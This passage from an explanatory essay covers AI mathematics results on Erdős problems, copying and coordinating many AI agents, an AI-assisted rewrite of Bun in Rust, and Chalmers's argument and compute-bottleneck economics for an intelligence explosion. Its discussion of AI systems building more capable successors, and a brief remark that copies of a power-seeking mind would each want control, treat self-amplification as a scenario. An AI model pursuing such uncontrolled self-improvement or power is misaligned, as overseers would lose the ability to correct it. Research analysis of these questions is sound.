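| 74 | Disproved | Yes | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
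| 126 | Proved | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | No | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | No | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | No | 0 of 172 | None |

The official run cost about $10,000 per solution, and all the attempts together cost about $44,000 per problem solved. The 14 successes came from only five problems. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, they would typically have been spread over about a dozen. Most of the problems seem to have been either fairly easy or nearly impossible for Astra, with only a few in between, where repeated attempts help most.

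But three failed attempts are weak evidence about any one problem. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, all three would fail about half the time. The attempts also varied in budget and method, and Adamczewski and Bloom say nobody has yet systematically measured how the number of solutions grows with the budget.

The need for a Lean proof may have kept the scores down. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier OpenAI result on another Erdős problem, whose proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The proof depended on a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library. Astra may therefore have found arguments that it lacked the resources to formalise.

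For example, Astra solved Problem 1, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which every possible selection has a different total. The powers of two have this property, but other sets can have it with a smaller largest number. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} goes up to 8, while {3, 5, 6, 7} goes up to only 7. Erdős posed the problem in 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". He conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Before Astra, the best known construction brought the largest number down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

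### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a much larger set, an unreleased model's new results on open problems. The company published 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families, each family with a main result and sometimes related arguments. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases for another 27 per cent. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of all the problems the model tried. Its true success rate may have been higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The published results include claimed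 proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers.

According to Leech and colleagues, 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it cannot check whether that statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

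Humans need to check the other proofs, and some have already failed. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics.

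Specialists have only begun to work through the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and considered only seven relevant, and that just one had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

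Those failures matter for judging what more thinking can do. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. The October release at least gives the approximate number of problems but does not identify the failures.

These results did not depend on giving a model vastly more thinking time than people have. OpenAI says that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chat service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at one million to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. A person speaking continuously would need between 80 and 1,700 hours to produce that many words, and a mathematician could easily spend that long on a hard problem. If each failed problem used as much computation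 as a successful one, the average cost per published result would be about 11 times higher, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

### New abilities or existing ones

These results may mean that more thinking time gives a model new abilities. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof supports this in a limited sense, because a model can complete some calculations only by writing down intermediate steps. Astra's solutions also contain mathematics that nobody knew before. Astra does not seem to have repeated a single memorised argument, since Bloom's initial examination suggested that its six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments and its four proofs of problem 126 also used three.

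Another interpretation is that more time only helps a model make better use of abilities it acquired in training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with the base models they were trained from. The reasoning models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models solved at least as many problems. The additional training seemed to make good solutions more likely without making many new ones possible.

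Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and found problems that their model could solve but the original could not, however many attempts it made. The two results are compatible if short training mainly brings out existing abilities and longer training also adds new ones. Neither result is evidence that a model gains new abilities merely from being run more often.

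The Erdős problems also suggest that better training helped more than many extra attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks progress on the 68 problems, lists 17 as solved by 29 October. Astra had solved five of these in Epoch's attempts, and OpenAI's October release solved many of the problems at once. Spending over $220,000 on Astra thus achieved less than OpenAI's model did with a few hours of computation per result. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's model did not have to produce a Lean proof within a fixed budget.

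Cheaper computing could let people afford more search. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload is falling by a factor of at least four a year. If this continued for ten years, the same money would buy about a million times as much computation, and the $220,000 of attempts would cost about 21 cents. A million times as many attempts would almost guarantee a solution to a problem on which Astra has a small chance of success, but might produce nothing on a problem that is beyond it.

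However, the distinction between thinking time and training is less clear when models are trained on the results of search. AlphaGo Zero's network became strong by learning to predict what its own searches would find. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that developers already use reasoning models similarly to create better training data for their successors. Extra thinking time could then lead to new abilities in the next model, though not in the one that did the thinking.

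Searching for longer works best where a computer can check the answer, as in board games, programming and formal mathematics. But a proof checker does not help anyone decide which mathematical questions are worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results in a proof) is often much harder than proving them. The October manuscripts may contain some evidence about this skill. Infobae reports that several mathematicians thought some of the questions were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have come up with, and suggested that the model itself had posed them. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

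## Many copies of the same mind

A digital mind is a program together with the contents of its memory, and a computer can copy both exactly. Genewein and colleagues liken the program to a person's DNA and the memory to a lifetime of experience. Identical twins share only the DNA, but a copied mind starts with both, so a copy of an experienced engineer is just as experienced. Hutter observed that once someone has developed a virtual mind, each further copy requires only memory to store it and computing power to run it. Raising and educating a human specialist takes more than twenty years, whereas sending the 140 gigabytes of weights in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model over a ten-gigabit connection would take about two minutes.

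Running the copies takes far more computing power than making them. A million emulations at normal speed need about as much hardware as one emulation running a million times faster. But the copies can run in different buildings or on different continents, whereas the single fast emulation's hardware has to fit into one small space.

### Work that divides into parts

According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom expected a collective of smaller minds to excel at tasks whose parts can be done at the same time. A thousand copies can check a thousand-page manual in the time one copy takes to check a page. They are much less useful for a proof in which each step depends on the one before, because only one copy could work at a time.

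*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a single fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. For example, a person working ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. The claim is right about thinking but not about dealing with the outside world. A million copies at normal speed could hold a million ordinary conversations at once, whereas the fast thinker would experience each conversation as lasting for years. The copies could also run ten drug programmes side by side instead of one after another, though each programme would take as long as before.

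If work divided perfectly, a million expert-level copies would do what Genewein and colleagues' 10,000 experts do in ten years, and would finish as quickly as the fast thinker.

### The cost of communication

Work rarely divides perfectly, so the workers have to talk. In a group of n members, each can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

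n(n − 1)/2

A group of ten members has 45 pairs, and a group of 1,000 has 499,500. If every pair needed five minutes a week to stay coordinated, each member would spend 45 minutes a week talking in the group of ten and 83 hours in the group of 1,000.

Large organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If everyone reports to one coordinator, n workers need only n channels, but the coordinator has to handle all of them. If no manager can handle more than ten people, an organisation of a million workers needs six levels of management, and information loses detail at each level. This may be one reason companies and governments react more slowly than the people in them, as *Superintelligence 5* observes.

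Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described the same problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). His best-known conclusion, Brooks's law, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He argued that this happens because some work cannot be divided, newcomers need training from people who are already busy, and a larger team has to communicate more.

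For example, suppose that ten programmers have two months of work left. Their manager hires ten more, who need two months of training that takes up half of the first group's time. After two months, half the work remains. All twenty then finish it in two more weeks, so the project ends two weeks later than it would have without the new staff. If a year of work had been left, hiring would have helped. Brooks admitted he was oversimplifying outrageously, and his evidence came mainly from his own experience.

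Ten exact copies of the original programmers would need no training because they would already know the project, and they could finish in one month if the work divided cleanly. Brooks's other two reasons apply to copies as much as to people.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

A group can also use its members to check one another, by having all of them answer the same question and taking a vote. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this in 1785. If 101 judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least 51 are right is

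Σ C(101, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from 101. The sum is about 0.98. If all the judges share the same errors, however, the vote is right only 60 per cent of the time, because it repeats one judge's answer 101 times.

Exact copies of an emulation that start from the same state and receive the same inputs all have the same thoughts. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its copies can disagree, but they still have the same tendencies. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each question right in the easy half of a test and a 30 per cent chance in the hard half. A single copy scores 60 per cent on average. A majority vote of 101 copies gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong, so it scores only about 50 per cent. The vote helps only on questions that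 the model is already more likely to get right than wrong.

Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. If each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the error of the average has variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With even a modest correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average never falls below σ²/10. A million copies with errors this correlated are therefore slightly worse than ten people who make their mistakes independently.

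### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six kinds of task, for 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. There were four team structures:

- In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers together, without comparing them or taking a vote.
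- In centralised teams, a coordinator assigned the work, checked the results and combined them.
- In decentralised teams, every agent could talk to every other, and they debated until they agreed.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator and also allowed some direct talk between agents.

The results depended heavily on the task. In the table, a gain of 81 per cent means the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

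| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
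| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One could read the news and regulations, another the company's filings, and a third could study its operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to cover these areas one at a time and searched each less thoroughly.

The steps in each Minecraft task had to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe was quick to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Only a third agent did any necessary work, and the team's messages used up computation it needed for planning.

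Mistakes also spread differently. Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the runs how much extra work errors caused, and put the increase at 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised ones. The failure rate rose much less, from 53 per cent of tasks for single agents to 63 per cent for independent teams. The coordinator clearly helped with some kinds of mistake. Agents in independent teams ignored something they had already established in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent in centralised teams.

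Replacing some copies with a weaker model might help a team because the weaker model makes different mistakes, but it also makes more of them. Among 13 mixed teams that searched the web, those with a coordinator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored two points higher.

*Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (Kim and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, July 2026) concluded that using a team of agents no longer helps once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from only six kinds of task, and the statistical term behind it was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for this. The financial and Minecraft results suggest that whether a task can be divided matters at least as much as how hard it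 is.

The experiment's design also limits what it shows about copying. To make the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computation as a single agent, so each member of a team of three had about a third as much. That is the right test for a company with a fixed budget. But someone who doubles both the number of copies and the number of computers gives each copy as much computation as before, and would probably get better results. The teams were also small, with at most nine agents, and the models date from 2025.

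Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of one to 32 agents on eight web programming tasks. The number of tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members and then rose, while the total kept rising. They call eight the most efficient size, but tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency because an agent that does nothing uses no tokens. They did not report how well the programs worked in this part of the study.

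They then tested a team with a central coordinator, modelled on Brooks's proposal that a software team should resemble a surgical team, with specialists supporting one lead. The team completed 84 per cent of the required features, compared with 51 per cent for MetaGPT, an existing multi-agent system, but it used four times as many tokens, which may explain much of the gain. In a comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the team completed 86 per cent and Claude Code 82. The team used about the same number of tokens and took a third longer.

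### Do larger groups decide more intelligently?

Human groups differ in ability, and psychologists disagree about why. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, much as individuals do on mental tests. The researchers attributed this to a factor they called collective intelligence. It correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members or with that of its most intelligent member. It was more closely related to how well members could read emotions in photographs of eyes and how evenly they shared the conversation.

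Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three similar studies and found that members' own IQs explained most of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and doubted that a general factor existed. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) then combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They found support for the factor and concluded that how a group works together matters more than the skill of its members.

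If Bates and Gupta are right, a group of copies will perform about as well as the original mind's ability predicts. If Woolley and colleagues are right, better organisation could improve the group's performance without any change to that mind. But results from groups of five are weak evidence about how groups of a million would perform.

Hutter wrote that there seems to be "no clear positive correlation" between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is. He considered a virtual society that uses all its extra computing power to add members. The society might produce more inventions per year, but each member's intelligence would stay limited. He noted that an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but that it is not obvious that colonies would keep getting more intelligent as they grew without limit.

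His doubt is reasonable for committees, where everyone has to agree on one answer, but science and markets mostly don't require that agreement. A physicist can try an idea without the consent of other physicists, and others can use the result if it holds up. When thousands do have to cooperate, they can sometimes do what no individual could. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors because building and running the detectors took that many people.

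Markets reduce the need for communication. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. If a mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing why. But prices also reflect shared errors, as in a bubble, when buyers copy one another. If the traders were all copies of one model, they would probably misjudge the same companies at the same time.

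The record of science also shows diminishing returns. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* counted important advances on four lists and reported that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed the number of scientists had grown by about as much, which would mean the extra scientists had added nothing. He blamed limited attention, since researchers can read only a small part of what others publish.

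Another participant, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. The first measurements on this one-atom-thick form of carbon were simple and led to a Nobel Prize. Within a few years, a publishable experiment required stacking sheets of different materials almost perfectly flat. He also asked whether anyone believed that science would progress as fast today with as few scientists as in the 1700s. His question is a good reply to the claim that more scientists add nothing to progress, but it doesn't settle how much they add. Copies would also face harder problems, but they could read far more of one another's work than human scientists can.

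### What copies can share

People pass on what they know slowly, by talking and writing. Copies of one model could skip this. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical models can share the learning signal itself. Each copy works out how its own experience suggests changing the weights, and all of them then apply the average of these changes:

new weights = old weights − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N

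Here g₁ to g_N are the gradients, which give the direction of change for each copy, and η sets the size of the step. Developers already train large models on many chips this way. If a thousand copies spent a year in a thousand different workplaces, each could in principle have learned from all of them by the end, which the members of a human profession cannot do.

Sharing what the copies learn has practical limits. Averaging 100 times as many gradients reduces the random error only tenfold. Genewein and colleagues also warn that records of what someone else did may lack the causal information a mind needs to learn to make decisions itself. Sharing also keeps the copies alike. A thousand copies that average everything they learn will have better judgement than one, but they will keep making the same mistakes as one another, so a vote among them is less useful than a vote among copies that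 have learned separately.

High bandwidth could also flatten organisations. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that can almost literally talk to every employee. A model with a context window of a million tokens could take in a 750-word report from each of 1,000 copies at once. If each manager coordinated 1,000 copies, two levels of management would be enough for a million workers, where people would need six. The coordinator would need to be good at combining many items in a long text, which was much harder for models in earlier tests than finding a single item.

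Copies may also cooperate more readily because they start with the same goals, though this depends on what the goals are. A thousand copies of someone who wants a cure for malaria all want the same outcome, but if the original wants to be the boss, each copy will want that position for itself.

According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups gain mainly from working in parallel and from having diverse specialists. They say it is an open question how far a collective of near-identical language models can achieve that diversity. Most current systems specialise their copies only superficially, by giving each a different role in its instructions. Developers could instead train one copy in tax law and another in chemistry, then make as many of each as they need.

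They also find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to a superintelligence. But this example combines numbers with speed, so it does not show that numbers alone would be enough.

### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

In May 2026, one engineer used many copies of a model to do in 11 days what he estimated would take a small team a full year. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote, reviewed and fixed the code in about 50 automated workflows.

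The work was unusually easy to divide because the program had 1,448 files. Sumner first spent three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and had it write the rules in a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on the rest. Within two minutes the copies were undoing one another's work, because they shared one version of the code and some ran commands that hid or discarded everyone's changes. He banned those commands and split the copies into four groups of 16, each with its own version.

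Sixty-four copies make 2,016 pairs, but few pairs had any reason to communicate. Each copy had its own file to translate, and all of them used the same translation guide. At the peak, they wrote 1,300 lines a minute.

Two other copies reviewed each piece of code. Sumner gave them only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found that code the compiler had accepted would free the same memory twice. As copies of the writer, the reviewers may have shared some of its blind spots. But their different instructions and information made their errors less like the writer's, and the compiler and Bun's tests, which check about a million conditions, were independent of Claude.

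Writing the code took only about two of the 11 days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* None of the new code compiled at first, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Getting the program to pass its tests and tidying the code took most of the remaining time. By Amdahl's law, using unlimited copies to write the code would have saved at most those two days.

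Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so his account is not independent. But the result does seem to work. In July Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the version of Claude Code on his computer, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Anthropic reports that its developers, working individually, moved ten code packages to new languages within a month.

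These projects were translations, so each old program defined what the new one should do. Sumner had also made the decisions that affected every file, such as choosing Rust, keeping the old design and replacing everything at once. Copies building a new program would first have to agree on a design, with no existing program or test suite to judge it by.

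## Programming skill turned on AI research itself

A program that writes programs can work on software like itself, whereas a person with a larger memory cannot use it to rebuild her own brain. A system with superhuman programming skill and otherwise ordinary abilities would not be a superintelligence by Good's definition, but it might write a better planner, a better memory system and eventually a successor with every ability it lacks. In that case, amplifying one ability would be enough to produce a superintelligence, although the superintelligence would be the successor and not the original system.

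### Direct and indirect reach

In the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that his three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually build the others. He contrasts this with direct reach, which is what a system can do without first building better tools or minds. He says present-day humanity also has the same indirect reach, if people can eventually create some form of superintelligence. But any of the three forms could create the other two much sooner than people could create the first.

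He finds direct reach harder to compare, because it depends on how fast or how large each system is. Other things being equal, a speed superintelligence should do best at tasks that require many steps in sequence. He considers the quality form the most capable in a vague sense, since it could solve problems that the others could not solve in practice.

A system that needs ten thousand years to build a superintelligence has the same indirect reach as one that needs a week, so equal indirect reach is a modest achievement. The important questions about an amplified programmer are how soon it could build the abilities it lacks and how much computing power it would need.

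### Chalmers's two premises

Chalmers worked out what such an argument requires, without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. He starts with two capacities, G and H. G helps to create systems with more of G, and H is a capacity we care about. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability.

The argument also needs a measure of what a system can build. Let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can give to another system it creates. Programming ability is self-amplifying if people can create systems that program better than they do, and if G strictly tracks G′ among the descendants of those systems. One capacity strictly tracks another if, for any two systems a and b with G(a) > G(b),

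G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

So if one system programs twice as well as another, the best programmer the first can create must be at least twice as good as the best the second can create.

Loose tracking is much less demanding. G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. For example, reasoning can improve far more slowly than programming, as long as enough programming ability brings any given level of reasoning.

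The argument then has two premises:

1. Programming ability is self-amplifying, starting from people.
2. Programming ability loosely tracks the reasoning ability.

If both are true, both abilities will rise far beyond the human level unless something stops these systems from using their capacity to build successors. Suppose that people create a system with 1.1 times their own programming ability. By strict tracking, it can create one at least 1.1 times as good as itself, and so on. A hundred-fold improvement in programming takes 49 generations. If a hundred-fold improvement in reasoning needs a thousand-fold improvement in programming, the improvement in reasoning takes 73 generations. The premises need to hold only for that many generations.

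Chalmers then weakens the second premise so that programming ability only has to track the capacity to create systems that reason well, rather than the ability to reason well oneself. An excellent programmer who is bad at biology might still write a program that is excellent at it. He also points out that the process could start below the human level, with a system that has poor abilities overall but can reliably improve itself.

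### Where each objection applies

The argument has separate premises, so critics have to choose which one to deny. The table sorts the main objections and gives replies from Chalmers's original paper and his later answer to critics.

| Objection | What it denies | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence is already near the maximum | Premise 1 | It would be surprising if evolution had just reached the limit |
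| Each generation improves less than the last | Premise 1 | Small differences in design ability can have large effects |
| Programming does not bring scientific or social skill | Premise 2 | It may bring the capacity to build systems that have them |
| Intelligence needs a body and a culture | Premise 2 | Developers can supply both, in robots or in simulation |
| Energy or money runs out | That nothing stops the process | Foreseeable energy is probably enough for many generations |
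| People or machines choose not to build successors | That nothing stops the process | Chalmers considers this the most likely obstacle |

AI systems that improve their successors might never reach superintelligence if each generation improves by less than the last. If the first generation improves by 10 per cent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5 and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that shrinking increases would reach a limit of this kind. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every generation to improve by at least a fixed amount. His reply answers the logical objection, but leaves open whether any real series of machines would meet the definition.

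He offers little positive evidence. He compares Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. But other people were working towards computers at the time, and engineers had to build them. We also can't infer from one famous success how much the next improvement in design ability would add.

A shortage of computers is hard to place in the table because, as Chalmers admits, the line between lacking a capacity and being prevented from using it is blurry. A programmer that could design a better AI but has no computers to train it on could be described either way. Most of the current dispute about AI research is about this kind of shortage.

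### A million times the labour on the same computers

AI research needs labour, which now includes the work of AI systems, and computing power for experiments. How much extra labour achieves with the same computers depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one can replace the other. If L is the amount of labour, K is the amount of computing power and both start at 1, the standard formula with equal weights is

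output = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L. The table holds computing power fixed and raises labour.

| Elasticity | Output with a million times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 14 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
| 2 | 250,000 times | Unlimited |

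At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(½ + ½/L). This is Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking and half computing. Weights of 1 − p and p give the law for any other split. So Amdahl's law describes research in which thinking and computing take turns and nobody reorganises the work. A higher elasticity means researchers can adapt, for example by spending more thought on the design of each experiment and running fewer of them.

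Equal weights are also an assumption, and they cannot suit every starting point. If an AI company's only computer were a man with an abacus, equal weights at an elasticity of 0.5 would imply that no amount of computing power could more than double what the company achieves, which is absurd. In that case, nearly all the weight should be on computing power. If today's laboratories are also very short of computers, the weight on labour is less than half, and extra programmers achieve even less than in the table.

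### Two estimates from the same data

The only direct attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research produced two contradictory estimates. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more computing power per employee as computing gets cheaper relative to wages. If it can easily replace one with the other, it will shift a great deal. In the simplest model,

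ln(computing power / staff) = σ · ln(wage / price of computing) + a constant

so the elasticity is the slope of a line through the data. The slope was 2.58. With equal weights, a million times the labour would then raise output more than 300,000-fold.

But a bigger model usually needs bigger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, which counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

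The two versions use different prices. One uses the price of a given amount of computation, which fell steeply relative to wages. Companies bought vastly more computation over the same period, which suggests that it substitutes easily for labor. The other version uses the price of an experiment near the largest scale, which rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. Companies kept paying for these experiments anyway, which looks as if they had no substitute.

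The data are not good enough to show which version is right. The staff figures do not separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The exact fraction does not affect the slope, but a fraction that changed over the years would. The assumption is worst for the second version, because it forces the number of possible large experiments to stay constant.

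Small experiments may help researchers get around limits on computing power. If a researcher can learn what works in a large model from a test a thousandth of its size, the same computers can run a thousand times as many useful tests. This could change Whitfill and Wu's conclusion if the advantage grows as AI researchers become better at extrapolating, but larger models would use up a fixed advantage. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but may learn little from small tests about what works at the largest scale. They call the evidence on computing power mixed.

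Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that inputs often complement each other elsewhere in the economy, so they probably do to some extent in AI research too. Epoch knew of no good estimate of how much. A better estimate would come from an experiment suggested in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. More cheaply, laboratories could ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

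### More tasks and cheaper workers

Many poor researchers may also be unable to replace a few good ones. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, research is divided into tasks, and AI improves research by performing a larger share of them (capability) or by doing more work per unit of computing power on those it can already do (efficiency).

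If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people set a ceiling. With a share α of the tasks automated and an unlimited supply of AI labour, research can be at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times as productive as with people alone. In this formula σ measures substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value he takes from an economic model by Epoch AI and does not estimate himself.

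| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 134,000 times |

When AI automates 50 per cent of tasks, the ceiling on the speed-up is higher than the two-fold limit in Amdahl's law, because the people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones. Going from 50 to 90 per cent raises the ceiling by much more than automating the first 50 per cent does.

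Capability alone is not enough either. If AI learns to do more tasks but the computers stay the same and it becomes no cheaper to run, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more work. For progress to accelerate by itself, each doubling of research effort must at least double both AI labour and the ceiling.

Tadepalli estimates that research labour at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold a year and AI efficiency about 2.5-fold. A doubling of effort therefore brings 1.07 doublings of AI labour, which is barely enough. For the ceiling, he uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task, and it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. After he removes the part of this growth due to larger computers, a doubling of effort brings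 3.45 doublings of the ceiling.

Neither estimate is precise. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of the simulations, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, an explosion is less likely than it seems from these simulations.

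### Code, releases and research in 2026

AI systems already do much of the programming in AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic calculated this second share by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each one.

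Both figures are self-reported. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, and Anthropic says its own models made the ratings. Even so, the gap between 80 and 26 per cent fits the idea that writing code is only part of research.

The limits in Tadepalli's model may explain why Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. In that model, with 26 per cent of tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour would make research only 1.8 to 2.2 times as productive. The comparison is rough, because AI also helps people with tasks it does not lead.

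Other measures of activity have risen much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

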